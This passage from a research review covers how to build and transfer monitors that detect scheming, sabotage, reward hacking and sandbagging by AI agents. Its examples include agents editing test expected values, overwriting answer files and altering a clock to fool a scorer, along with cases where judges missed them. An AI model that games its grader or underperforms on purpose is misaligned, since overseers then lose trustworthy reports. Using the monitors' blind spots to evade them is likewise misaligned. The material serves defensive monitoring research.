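Developers can also have a language model generate entire trajectories. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) did this for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its users would not want. It used two methods, each producing 1,000 trajectories. In STRIDE, one model writes a whole trajectory and revises it until a second model rates it as realistic. In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another plays the tools.

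If a filter for synthetic data looks for scheming in the same way as the monitor, it will discard the well-hidden cases that neither can spot, leaving a dataset that looks easier than the real problem. Storf and colleagues instead gave their filter the intended plan of attack, so it only had to confirm that the agent had carried it out.

They used the synthetic runs to choose among 15 prompts and three language models for a prompted judge. They then tested the chosen judges on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real software environments. The measure was partial AUROC, the average share of bad runs caught across false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and chance is 0.1. The judge chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866.

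Tuning a judge on 1,000 runs from the real environments gave only 0.81, so this comparison shows no transfer gap. However, the researchers put limited effort into it and used only some of the environments, so 0.81 probably understates what such tuning can achieve. The test also covered only successful sabotage. The researchers removed runs in which the agent tried a side task and failed, about 49% of those with a side task, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that detecting successes well does not guarantee detecting attempts.

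Further tuning mostly didn't help. When Storf and colleagues rewrote the best prompts, by hand or automatically, results on the real environments usually stayed the same or got worse, although hand-editing improved the STRIDE judge. Fine-tuning an open model on all 2,000 synthetic runs worked no better than choosing a good prompt for it. *Telling FIBS* found steady gains from more data, but the smallest training set in its scaling test had more than 2,000 runs, so the results may not conflict. A thousand examples may also be enough when the data are used only to choose the best of 45 combinations of prompt and model.

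#### Prompted or natural misbehaviour

Most of these datasets contain misbehaviour that models were asked to produce. Natural examples are more realistic, but scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, built the MALT dataset by going through its own test runs. It contains 10,919 runs from 403 tasks and 21 models, but only 103 natural cases of reward hacking. Another 1,505 runs come from models that METR had prompted to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

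METR tested several prompted judges on the manually reviewed runs, without training any of them on the data. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking was natural and the sandbagging almost entirely prompted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prompting from the effect of the type of misbehaviour. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judges made them worse at detecting sandbagging, some of which shows up only in the reasoning. It made little difference for reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code.

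The judges also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to speed up a program, changed the clock so the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. It labelled the change a "performance trick" in a comment, and a judge built on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0.

Prompted runs can contain clues that natural ones lack. METR's agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task. METR had another model rewrite those passages, and put all the remaining runs through the same process so that signs of editing would not distinguish the prompted runs.

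That works for a monitor that reads text, but a probe reads activations that the instruction has already influenced. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples in Kumar's dataset of factual questions, the model may not have lied, because it answered correctly despite being told to deceive. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model separated these examples from honest ones as well as it did real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000. It had apparently learned to detect the instruction to deceive, so it might miss an agent that deceives without being told to.

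The sabotage in the FIBS tests was prompted too, so the probes may have benefited from the same effect. But they can't have relied on the instruction alone, since the steps before the sabotage began were labelled good. Better evidence comes from a test with no instruction to lie, in which models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes scored at least 98% at separating false answers from truthful ones, except on the smallest model. The test used only answers that a judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful, and borderline answers would have been harder to classify.

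Natural reward hacking is also difficult to produce on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt that used reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with exploitable graders. Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When not asked to hack, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models still hacked in about 25% of cases, and Qwen models in fewer than 5%. A dataset of natural hacks could therefore come mostly from the models that hack most readily, which makes it especially important to hold some models' runs out of training.

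#### Varied style

A change of style can lower a probe's score even when the deception stays the same. Kumar asked models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot, a poet and a child. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on plain text fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485, slightly below chance. A probe trained on plain text plus four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four.

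The second probe also read a different layer of the model, so the small amount of added variety may not account for all of the large gain. The table shows the effect of each change separately on the four unseen styles.

| Probe for the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Plain text only, original layer | 0.485 |
| Plain text only, new layer | 0.921 |
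| Plain text and four styles, new layer | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the new layer. At the same layer, the varied training data added about 0.06, as it did on the 4-billion-parameter model. That gain is still useful because it removes more than three quarters of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score. Kumar chose the new layer while training with varied styles, so the extra styles may also have helped identify a better layer. Either way, a developer whose probe fails on a new style should try other layers before collecting more data.

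### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a matching probe for each, instead of looking for a universal detector. *Telling FIBS*, however, gets its best results from a general probe trained on 28 families at once.

"Universal probe" means different things in the two papers. In the first, it is a linear classifier trained on one pair of instructions and about 200 facts. Its failure on other kinds of deception shows that narrow training doesn't transfer, but is little evidence about a probe trained on many kinds. A single linear direction may also be too simple. When Kumar limited probes to one dimension of the activations, they scored only 0.61–0.80 even on familiar lies, whereas with five dimensions they scored at least 0.90 on every model.

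The case for targeted probes is also weaker than the rise from 0.689 to 0.797 suggests, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. To check how much of the rise was luck, they picked the best of 16 probes on half of each dataset. The same probe was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

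But a developer has to pick a probe before seeing any results. To test whether knowing the kind of deception helps with that choice, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds their probes targeted. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had such strongly correlated scores that they probably detect much the same thing.

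The FIBS monitor is partly targeted. Its training is general, but the inserted question specifies which falsehood the probe should detect, and on BashArena it specified the exact type of misbehaviour. This may be the most practical compromise so far, because a developer can adapt the monitor to a new threat by rewriting one sentence instead of collecting data and training another probe.

The FIBS result shows that a single probe, trained mostly on artificial conversations, can detect sabotage by agents in two environments it never trained on. The researchers didn't train a probe on only the most relevant families, so the result doesn't show whether a targeted probe would have done better. They also didn't leave families out of training to test how well the probe handles a missing kind of deception. Both agent benchmarks involve the same basic misbehaviour, a side task that the agent knows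 the user didn't request. Reward hacking can be less clear-cut, because an agent that writes code to fit only the visible tests may regard that as what the user asked for, in which case its "No" is not a knowing falsehood.

Running several targeted probes together raises the total false positive rate. If each of five probes wrongly flags 1% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 4.9%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe needs a stricter threshold and will miss more of the deception it targets. A general probe trained on varied data is therefore a sensible default, and a targeted probe is worth using only if it does better on held-out tasks at the same total false positive rate.

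## Abstracting and anonymising the text a scorer reads

Developers can change the text a scorer reads so that runs of a new task look more like the runs it trained on, instead of training it on more kinds of task. Abstraction does this by replacing concrete details with more general ones. Anonymisation, its mildest form, replaces only names and identifiers with consistent placeholders.

There is some reason to expect that abstracting and anonymising the text would help a scorer transfer to new tasks. Wu and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy when only the wording or the variable names changed, so what they had learned depended partly on details unrelated to quality.

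### What abstraction can gain and lose

A bound similar to the one that Chen and Xia describe shows both the attraction and the risk. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ with error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

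Half the divergence, $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$, measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers of this kind. Any two such classifiers disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those shares for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve.

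To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Abstraction is meant to shrink the divergence, but it can also raise $\lambda$. The invented figures below illustrate how the two effects can trade off.

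| What the scorer reads | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw runs | 2% | 60% | 1% | 63% |
| Moderately abstract runs | 4% | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Very abstract runs | 5% | 2% | 45% | 52% |

The bound is an upper limit on error, so a scorer that reads raw runs may do far better than 63% implies. But if $\lambda$ is large, no scorer of that kind can do well on both source and target, whatever the other terms are.

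Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that if a scorer could have learned the abstraction for itself, imposing it can never increase the divergence or reduce $\lambda$. Imposing the abstraction only removes classifiers from consideration, which leaves fewer pairs that could disagree and fewer candidates for the best joint classifier. Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled runs, but $\lambda$ depends on target labels. They may therefore see the tasks growing more alike without noticing that the scorer has lost information it needs, such as the permission that separates an authorised test edit from a hack.

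Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct an extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The source inputs are numbers from −1 to 0, with the upper half labelled positive, and the target inputs are numbers from 1 to 2, with the lower half labelled positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input correctly. Shifting both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 makes their inputs indistinguishable, but each number then has opposite labels in the two domains. The divergence falls to zero, while $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.

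An experiment with real text shows that similar reductions in divergence can have opposite effects on error. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a model to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time, and the labelling error on the abstracts was 25.3%. Compressing the features at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 56%, close to guessing, but raised the labelling error to 56.1%. (The paper's text describes this as an improvement, but its table contradicts that.) A third method described words by how often they occur near words common to both kinds of text. It made the two kinds about as hard to tell apart as random compression did, but lowered the labelling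 error to 21.6%.

Making source and target runs indistinguishable is also the wrong goal if the rate of misbehaviour differs between them. Suppose half the source runs are hacks but only 10% of the target runs are. If abstraction makes the two sets look the same overall, a scorer that is perfect on the source will flag half the target runs, so it will be wrong on at least 40% of all target runs. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound of this kind. A good abstraction should therefore make hacks look alike across tasks, and good runs look alike across tasks, while keeping hacks distinguishable from good runs.

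### Five methods applied to two hacks

Two runs can contain the same hack but have almost no words in common. In the first, a user asks an agent to correct a rounding bug in `invoice.py` so that `test_invoice.py` passes. The test fails because it expects 108.25 and the program returns 108.24. The agent changes the expected value to 108.24 and runs the test again. In the second, a user asks an agent to predict which customers will cancel and save the predictions in `predictions.csv`, which `score.py` compares with `answers.csv`. The agent overwrites `answers.csv` with its predictions and runs `score.py`.

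The table shows what a scorer would read under each method.

| Record | Invoice task | Data task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Test output: expected 108.25, got 108.24. Replace 108.25 with 108.24 in `test_invoice.py`. Run `test_invoice.py`. | Copy `predictions.csv` over `answers.csv`. Run `score.py`. |
| Placeholders | Test output: expected VALUE_1, got VALUE_2. Replace VALUE_1 with VALUE_2 in FILE_2. Run FILE_2. | Copy FILE_1 over FILE_3. Run FILE_2. |
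| Typed events | MODIFY FILE_2 (role: grader's reference; user's permission: none). RUN FILE_2 (role: grader). | MODIFY FILE_3 (role: grader's reference; user's permission: none). RUN FILE_2 (role: grader). |
| Neutral rewrite | The agent modifies the grader's reference, then runs the grader. | The agent modifies the grader's reference, then runs the grader. |
| Summary | Request: correct a program. Changed: the expected value, to match the program's output. Checked by: the test, after the change. | Request: predict cancellations. Changed: the correct answers, to match the agent's predictions. Checked by: the scoring script, after the change. |
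| Checklist | Did the test's expected values change? Yes. Did the user ask for that? No. Did the test run afterwards? Yes. | Did the answer file change? Yes. Did the user ask for that? No. Did the scoring script run afterwards? Yes. |

#### Consistent placeholders

A program or language model finds the names and identifiers in a run and gives each a type, such as file, person or value. It numbers each one when it first appears and uses the same placeholder for it everywhere, including inside commands and their output. *TrajLong* (2026) removes identifiers from agents' runs to protect privacy. Its list of what to look for is useful here and covers names, email addresses, personal file paths, the author fields in version-control records, IP addresses and internal domains.

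Numbering the placeholders matters as much as replacing the values. In the invoice record, VALUE_2 appears both as the program's wrong output and as the new expected value, so a reader can still see that the agent copied the error into the test. If every number became VALUE, the reader couldn't see this.

Placeholders take little work to add, and a human reviewer with the key can recover the original names. But the two records still look quite different, because the commands haven't changed. The program must also recognise different names for the same thing. An agent may refer to a file as `test_invoice.py`, then as `./test_invoice.py`, and later change every file matching `test_*`. If the program treats these as unrelated files, it loses the link between the edit and the test.

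#### Typed events

Typed events replace the commands as well. A model reads the task text and gives each object a role, such as input data, the agent's deliverable, the grader, or the reference the grader checks against. It then translates each command into one of a small set of actions, and records the object's role and any permission the user gave. In the invoice task, the test file is both grader and reference, because it contains the check and the expected value.

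The roles are needed to tell a hack from an honest run. In an honest run of the data task, the agent writes its predictions to the deliverable and runs the scoring script. Without roles, this run and the hack both become "modify a file, then run a file". With roles, the two hacks in the table match each other and differ from the honest run.

Developers can draw on an existing set of actions, such as Act-ONOMY, a taxonomy that *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes for describing what agents do at runtime. Some evidence also suggests that coded events keep useful information. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had several language models read runs and build a codebook of behaviour, adding categories until new runs yielded no more. Across six collections of runs, the codebooks recovered 73–91% of the kinds of failure that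 human annotators had listed. When used as features, they also predicted failure better than a language model that judged runs directly, whether or not that model was given a few examples. But each codebook is specific to one task, so the result doesn't show that a scorer trained on coded events would work on another.

#### A rewrite in task-neutral words

A fixed list of actions can't cover every command, so a developer can ask a language model to describe the run in words that fit any task. A scorer built on a language model can probably read this ordinary prose more easily than a custom notation.

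The rewriter needs examples that show how general its text should be. The taxonomy in HackBench, a test of monitors described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), could supply them because it pairs general descriptions with concrete cases. For example, it pairs the general description of using held-out data in training, model selection or prediction with the case of an agent that added the test set to its training data and repeated it up to ten times.

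The main danger is that the rewriter judges the behaviour, which is the scorer's job. If it writes "tampers with" for one edit and "updates" for another, the scorer can copy that judgement, which may be wrong on a new task. The prompt should therefore require neutral verbs and the facts that bear on the verdict, including permission. If a maintainer had asked the agent to update the expected value, "modifies the grader's reference, then runs the grader" would still be true of the run, but the scorer would also need "as the user asked".

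#### Summary before judgement

Summarising a run leaves out details as well as rewording them. One model writes the summary under fixed headings, such as the request, what the agent changed and how the result was checked, and a second model judges only the summary. This should help most with long runs, where a single suspicious command may be among hundreds of harmless ones. The summaries are also of similar length for every task, so the scorer can't flag a run just because the task was long.

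But a summariser that hasn't been told which details matter may omit a crucial edit. The fixed headings reduce that risk. For example, a heading that lists every file changed outside the requested deliverable makes an edited answer file hard to leave out.

#### A checklist for each task

The checklist keeps the concrete details and changes the questions to suit each task. Before seeing any run, a language model reads the task text and writes questions about what would count as misbehaviour on that task. A general scorer then answers them from the run. The questions in the table mention different files, but the answers for both tasks are yes, no, yes. A rule learned from such answers on one task can apply directly to another.

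The checklist's advantage is that knowledge of the new task comes from its description instead of labelled runs, and the question about permission makes that information hard to lose. *Telling FIBS* similarly adapts a general probe to a new threat by changing one inserted question. A checklist covers only the hacks its writer thought of, so it needs at least one open question, such as whether anything else in the run affected the grade.

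These arguments give reasons to try rewrites, summaries and checklists, but they don't measure how much the methods help. The methods also combine well. For example, a developer could insert placeholders first, extract events from the result, and give the scorer the events together with the checklist.

### Writing the abstract version first

All five methods start with a concrete run and remove detail. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, instead write an abstract chain of reasoning, make a faulty copy of it, and add the same concrete story to both.

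The chains consist of facts labelled F0, F1 and so on, each true or false, and rules that connect them. Chi and Wang build the data in four steps:

1. A program works backwards from a conclusion to build a correct chain, and a symbolic prover confirms that each step follows from the facts available.
2. The program picks a step in the chain and inserts an error that suits the rule used there, such as treating "exactly one of these is true" as "at least one is true".
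3. It recomputes every later step as if the faulty conclusion were true, then checks that the faulty step really doesn't follow from the steps before it. (Some errors, such as circular reasoning, need a different check.)
4. A language model invents a person, a background story and a sentence for each fact, and uses them to translate both chains.

One of their examples is about a baker called Monkey Buns. The correct chain establishes that he makes pastries shaped like animals, and uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The faulty chain reaches the same conclusion without first establishing the fact about the pastries. Both chains have the same topic, name and correct final answer, that he never took over the family bakery, so a reward model can't use any of these to tell them apart.

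Chi and Wang trained process reward models on 20,000 of these instances, covering 11 types of error, and used them to choose among eight answers to each problem from seven logic datasets. The average score was 0.591 with a Llama-based reward model, compared with 0.528 when the untrained model chose. For Qwen, the score rose from 0.567 to 0.615. The best rival reward models, trained on other process data, scored only slightly lower, at 0.575 and 0.610.

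The gain may also be smaller than that from majority voting, a much simpler method. The paper reports an average of 0.574 for majority voting among the eight Llama answers, but the seven voting scores it lists average 0.609, which is higher than the reward model's average. On one dataset, the reported voting score is higher than a perfect selector's, which is impossible. The Llama comparison needs correcting before anyone relies on it. For Qwen, voting averages 0.540, and the reward model is clearly ahead.

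The transfer test used ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first error in a mathematical solution. Results are F1 scores out of 100, which fall if the model misses errors or raises false alarms.

| Training data | Average F1 on four maths sets |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| 5,000 symbolic instances | 10.0 |
| 20,000 symbolic instances | 19.2 |

The reward model had seen no mathematical derivations during this training, so some of what it learned from stories about bakers transferred. But Chi and Wang acknowledge that 19.2 is still a low score, and some of the gain may come from learning what kind of verdict to give, which the untrained model had never practised. They also didn't train on pairs with different surface stories for comparison, so the improvement could come entirely from the precise error labels rather than the shared story.

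A similar method might work for monitors. A developer could write one abstract sequence in which an agent modifies its deliverable and runs the grader, and another in which it modifies the grader's reference first. A language model could then turn this pair into matching versions for an invoice task, a data task and many others, keeping the files and user the same within each pair. This would suit misbehaviour that an explicit rule can define better than vaguer kinds, such as code written to fit only the visible tests. Chi and Wang mention the same limitation, since their method depends on reasoning with a clear logical form.

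### Tests of abstraction

A direct test would be to train two copies of a scorer on the same source runs, one on the raw text and the other on the abstracted text, and compare them on unseen tasks. Such tests appear to be rare for both monitors and reward models.

The nearest test of this is in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the source of the command-line runs that Belenky and colleagues used. The researchers made two altered versions of each hack, one with the agent's reasoning rewritten to remove explicit mentions of hacking and one with all the agent's commentary deleted. A prompted judge detected both less well than the originals. But file names, commands and task details were unchanged, and the judge had no source tasks to transfer from. The experiment measures how much a judge relies on an agent's reasoning, and gives little indication of what anonymising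 the task would do.

#### Older evidence from fact verification

More direct comparisons exist in fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing words with their types is called delexicalisation in this field. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. A model could learn to rely on that phrase, a shortcut that would be useless on other data.

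Researchers trained a small neural network on one of two datasets and tested it on the other. FEVER pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia, and FNC pairs headlines with news articles. The researchers tried deleting names, replacing each name with its type, and replacing each name with its type and a number that stayed the same in claim and evidence. In a further version, they also replaced ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories.

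Two years later, Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, repeated the test with BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They used more specific categories of names and added a second training method. In this method, a "teacher" model reads the original text while a "student" reads the version with placeholders, and training rewards the student for matching both the teacher's predictions and the correct labels.

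| Model and text | Trained on FEVER, tested on FNC | Trained on FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 network, original text | 48.9% | about 41% |
| Names deleted | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Types only | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Types with consistent numbers | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| The same, with other words also replaced | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| BERT, original text | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| Types with consistent numbers | 54.3% | 63.0% |
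| The same, with a teacher | 73.1% | 74.6% |

The 2019 results support consistent placeholders over simpler forms of anonymisation. Placeholders that gave only a type, without a number, did worse than the original text in both directions of transfer, although Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking methods helped. Numbering the placeholders consistently turned the loss into a gain of about five points. Replacing other words as well helped in one direction and hurt in the other, so no single level of abstraction was best, even for two versions of the same task.

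With BERT, using placeholders alone made transfer 10 to 15 points worse. Mithun and colleagues think the placeholders removed too much information. For example, replacing "China" with a numbered placeholder for a country removes the clue that the text is about Asia. The student with a teacher did better than a BERT model that read the original text, but the researchers didn't test a teacher and student that both read the original. The gain could therefore come from the extra training alone.

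The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 73% of FNC pairs are labelled "unrelated". If the test portion has a similar mix, always answering "unrelated" would beat every 2019 score and roughly match the best 2021 score.

The BERT result is the closer analogy for today's scorers, because they are also built on pretrained models. It is a reason not to assume that replacing names will improve transfer. But knowledge about China from pretraining can help a model check a claim about China, whereas a file's name usually matters to a monitor only as a sign of the file's role. If the record states that role, replacing the name may remove much less useful information. Only a test on agents' runs can settle which consideration matters more.

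### Checks before using an abstraction

Equivalent runs should produce equivalent records. A developer can test this by renaming the files in a run, changing the values, or swapping two commands that don't affect each other, then checking whether the abstract record changes. Hand-written pairs such as the invoice and data hacks test the harder case of equivalence across tasks. A language model may describe the same run differently each time, so it should process each run several times. The tests also need pairs whose records should differ, such as an authorised and an unauthorised edit of the same test file, because otherwise an abstraction that gave every run the same record would pass.

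A person who reads only the abstract record should still be able to recover the label. To test this, one group of reviewers can label a sample of raw runs from held-out tasks while another labels only the abstract records of those runs. If the second group agrees with the first much less often than two people reading raw runs agree with each other, the abstraction has removed information needed to label the runs. Counting the labels of runs with identical records can reveal the same problem. Suppose 200 labelled runs, 170 of them hacks and 30 authorised edits, have identical abstract records. Any scorer that reads only the record must give all 200 the same score, so at any threshold it will be wrong about at least 30 of them.

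The record should also contain no clues to the label. As in METR's dataset, good and bad runs need to go through the same process, and the model that abstracts them must not see their labels. Bercovich and colleagues altered only the hacks and compared them with unaltered good runs. Their judge wasn't trained on these runs, but a monitor trained on such data could learn that missing commentary means a hack. Chi and Wang tell their translator whether a step is faulty, so they forbid words such as "mistake", "invalid" and "unsupported" in the text the reward model reads. A list of forbidden words can't catch every difference in style, so it is worth repeating the word-count and length baselines on the abstract records and adding a count of the placeholders.

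A developer can check how much of the task is still visible by training a classifier to tell source records from target records. If the classifier's error is $e$ on equal numbers of each, Ben-David and colleagues show that $2(1-2e)$ estimates a simpler version of the divergence in their bound. This estimate is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The check should use only good runs, because a difference in hack rates would otherwise make the two sets distinguishable even if the abstraction were perfect.

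*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks and finds stable patterns of behaviour that belong to the underlying model, after controlling for the task and the harness. A sequence of typed events could therefore reveal which model produced a run even without any of its words, so abstraction doesn't remove the need to hold some models' runs out of training.

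An abstraction that passes these checks may still make the scorer worse, as placeholders did with BERT. The way to find out is to train one scorer on the raw runs, one on the abstract records and one on both, then compare all three on the same held-out tasks.

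## Making the learned representation less task-specific

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and remove task details inside the model. The model reads the full record, but the scorer uses only the parts of the model's activations that seem to depend little on the task.

Making the representation less task-specific can help because a probe may have the right information but weight it badly. Suppose two directions in the activations separate lies from honest answers in the source data. One is high for flat denials, and the other is high for answers that leave out details. Both are +1 for a typical lie and −1 for a typical honest answer. Denial is the less noisy signal, so training gives it a weight of 3 and omission a weight of 1. A typical lie then scores 4 and a typical honest answer scores −4.

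On the target task, liars make vague excuses, while honest agents deny wrongdoing and explain what they did. The denial values swap, so a lie scores −3 + 1 = −2 and an honest answer scores 3 − 1 = 2. The probe therefore rates the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie, although the omission term alone would have ranked them correctly.

### Choosing the directions a probe can use

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, searched the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for directions that transfer. They trained probes on 231 answers from role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie, and tested them on three other kinds of deception. In the first, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In the second, it has already hidden this and must confirm that it used none. The third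 is sandbagging.

The researchers averaged the activations at layer 15 over each answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions, all at right angles to one another, in which the source activations vary most, and kept the first 100.

Those 100 components held enough information for all three targets. Probes trained on the target data using only these components had AUROCs of 0.936 on the reports, 0.950 on the confirmations and 0.869 on sandbagging. Probes trained on role-play using all the activations had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606.

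To see whether a better choice of components would help, Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search. At each step, the search trains a probe on the role-play answers with each remaining component added to the set in turn, and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. The final sets averaged 8 to 15 components, and the researchers tested them on target examples that the search had not used.

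The probe's weights still came only from role-play, but its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The search needs labels from the target task, so these figures show roughly what a good choice of components could achieve, not what a developer could expect on an unlabelled task.

The useful components were mostly different from those the ordinary probe relied on. Of the 15 components with the most weight in the role-play probe, the search chose only one for the reports, one for sandbagging and none for the confirmations. Choosing the components that mattered most to a target-trained probe didn't work reliably either, and on sandbagging the result was worse than chance. Even if a component separates lies from honest answers on the target, training on the source data can give it the wrong weight.

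Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. They ran this twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times. No component scored higher than 6.

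| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the confirmations, the ordinary probe already transferred well, so there was little to gain.

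The descriptions are easy to read but not always a good guide. One component, rated 6, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which sounds general. Another, rated 3, contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of projects, and the rating seems right because the difference is one of topic. But the greedy search chose this second component for both the reports and sandbagging.

The study covers one model, one layer and one source dataset. The choice of layer may matter a lot, since changing it produced most of the recovery in Kumar's tests of style. The researchers also ran no causal test, such as removing a component while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes, so the descriptions may not capture what the components do. The 19 components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 left over, but the researchers don't report a comparison with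 random sets of 19. Some of the gain could come from dropping the few components that mislead the ordinary probe.

### Training away the difference between tasks

Domain-invariant training changes the representation. It needs labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. One part of the network, the critic, learns to tell source examples from target examples by their representations, while the rest learns to make those representations indistinguishable. A scoring head learns from the source labels at the same time.

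*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applied this to reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small model. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the source representations would have to move to match the target ones. The table gives accuracy on pairs, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human ratings. In the first two rows, the figures in the last column are averages over the separate test sets.

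| Source → target | Source training only | With domain-invariant training | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Tidied-up posts → original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples → full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The method worked best for transfer between languages, where translation changes the words but hardly affects which answer is better. On the essays, it closed only 14% of the gap, and two simpler methods that trained the model further on predicting text did about as well (0.562 and 0.558). Judging a long essay probably involves qualities, such as structure, that short arguments don't show.

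This method also suits preference data, but may not suit monitoring data as well. Each preference pair contains one better and one worse answer, so the share of good answers is the same in the source and target tasks. In monitoring data, the rate of misbehaviour can differ widely between tasks. When it does, making the representations match causes errors, as it does with abstracted text.

For example, if half the source runs but only a tenth of the target runs are hacks, and the representations match completely, the error rates on source and target must add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers partly matched representations:

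$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_Y-d_Z\big)^2,$$

where $d_Y$ measures how much the label frequencies differ between source and target, $d_Z$ measures how much the representations differ, and $d_Y$ is at least as large as $d_Z$. In the example, this general bound is only 0.07, much looser than 0.4. The training can't see these errors, because it reduces the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound while $\lambda$ can grow.

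The same problem appeared when Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise digits across three image collections with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the source collection kept improving, so a developer without target labels would have seen no reason to stop training.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ between source and target. As with abstraction, it is better to match hacks with hacks and good runs with good runs. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that matching by class is incompatible with matching the two sets overall, because the classes occur in different proportions in each set. Matching by class also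 requires some idea of which target runs are hacks. A developer who can estimate the target's hack rate from a small labelled sample could instead resample the source runs to that rate before training the critic.

### Rewards that survive changed dynamics

For agents, one detail that changes between tasks is what their actions do, which researchers call the dynamics of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and developers can then use that reward to train an agent where the dynamics are different. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, adding a bonus of

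$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ doesn't change which behaviour is best. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and the bonuses largely cancel over a whole run. But if the learned reward attaches the bonus to an action, such as "turn left here", it becomes misleading when that action leads somewhere else.

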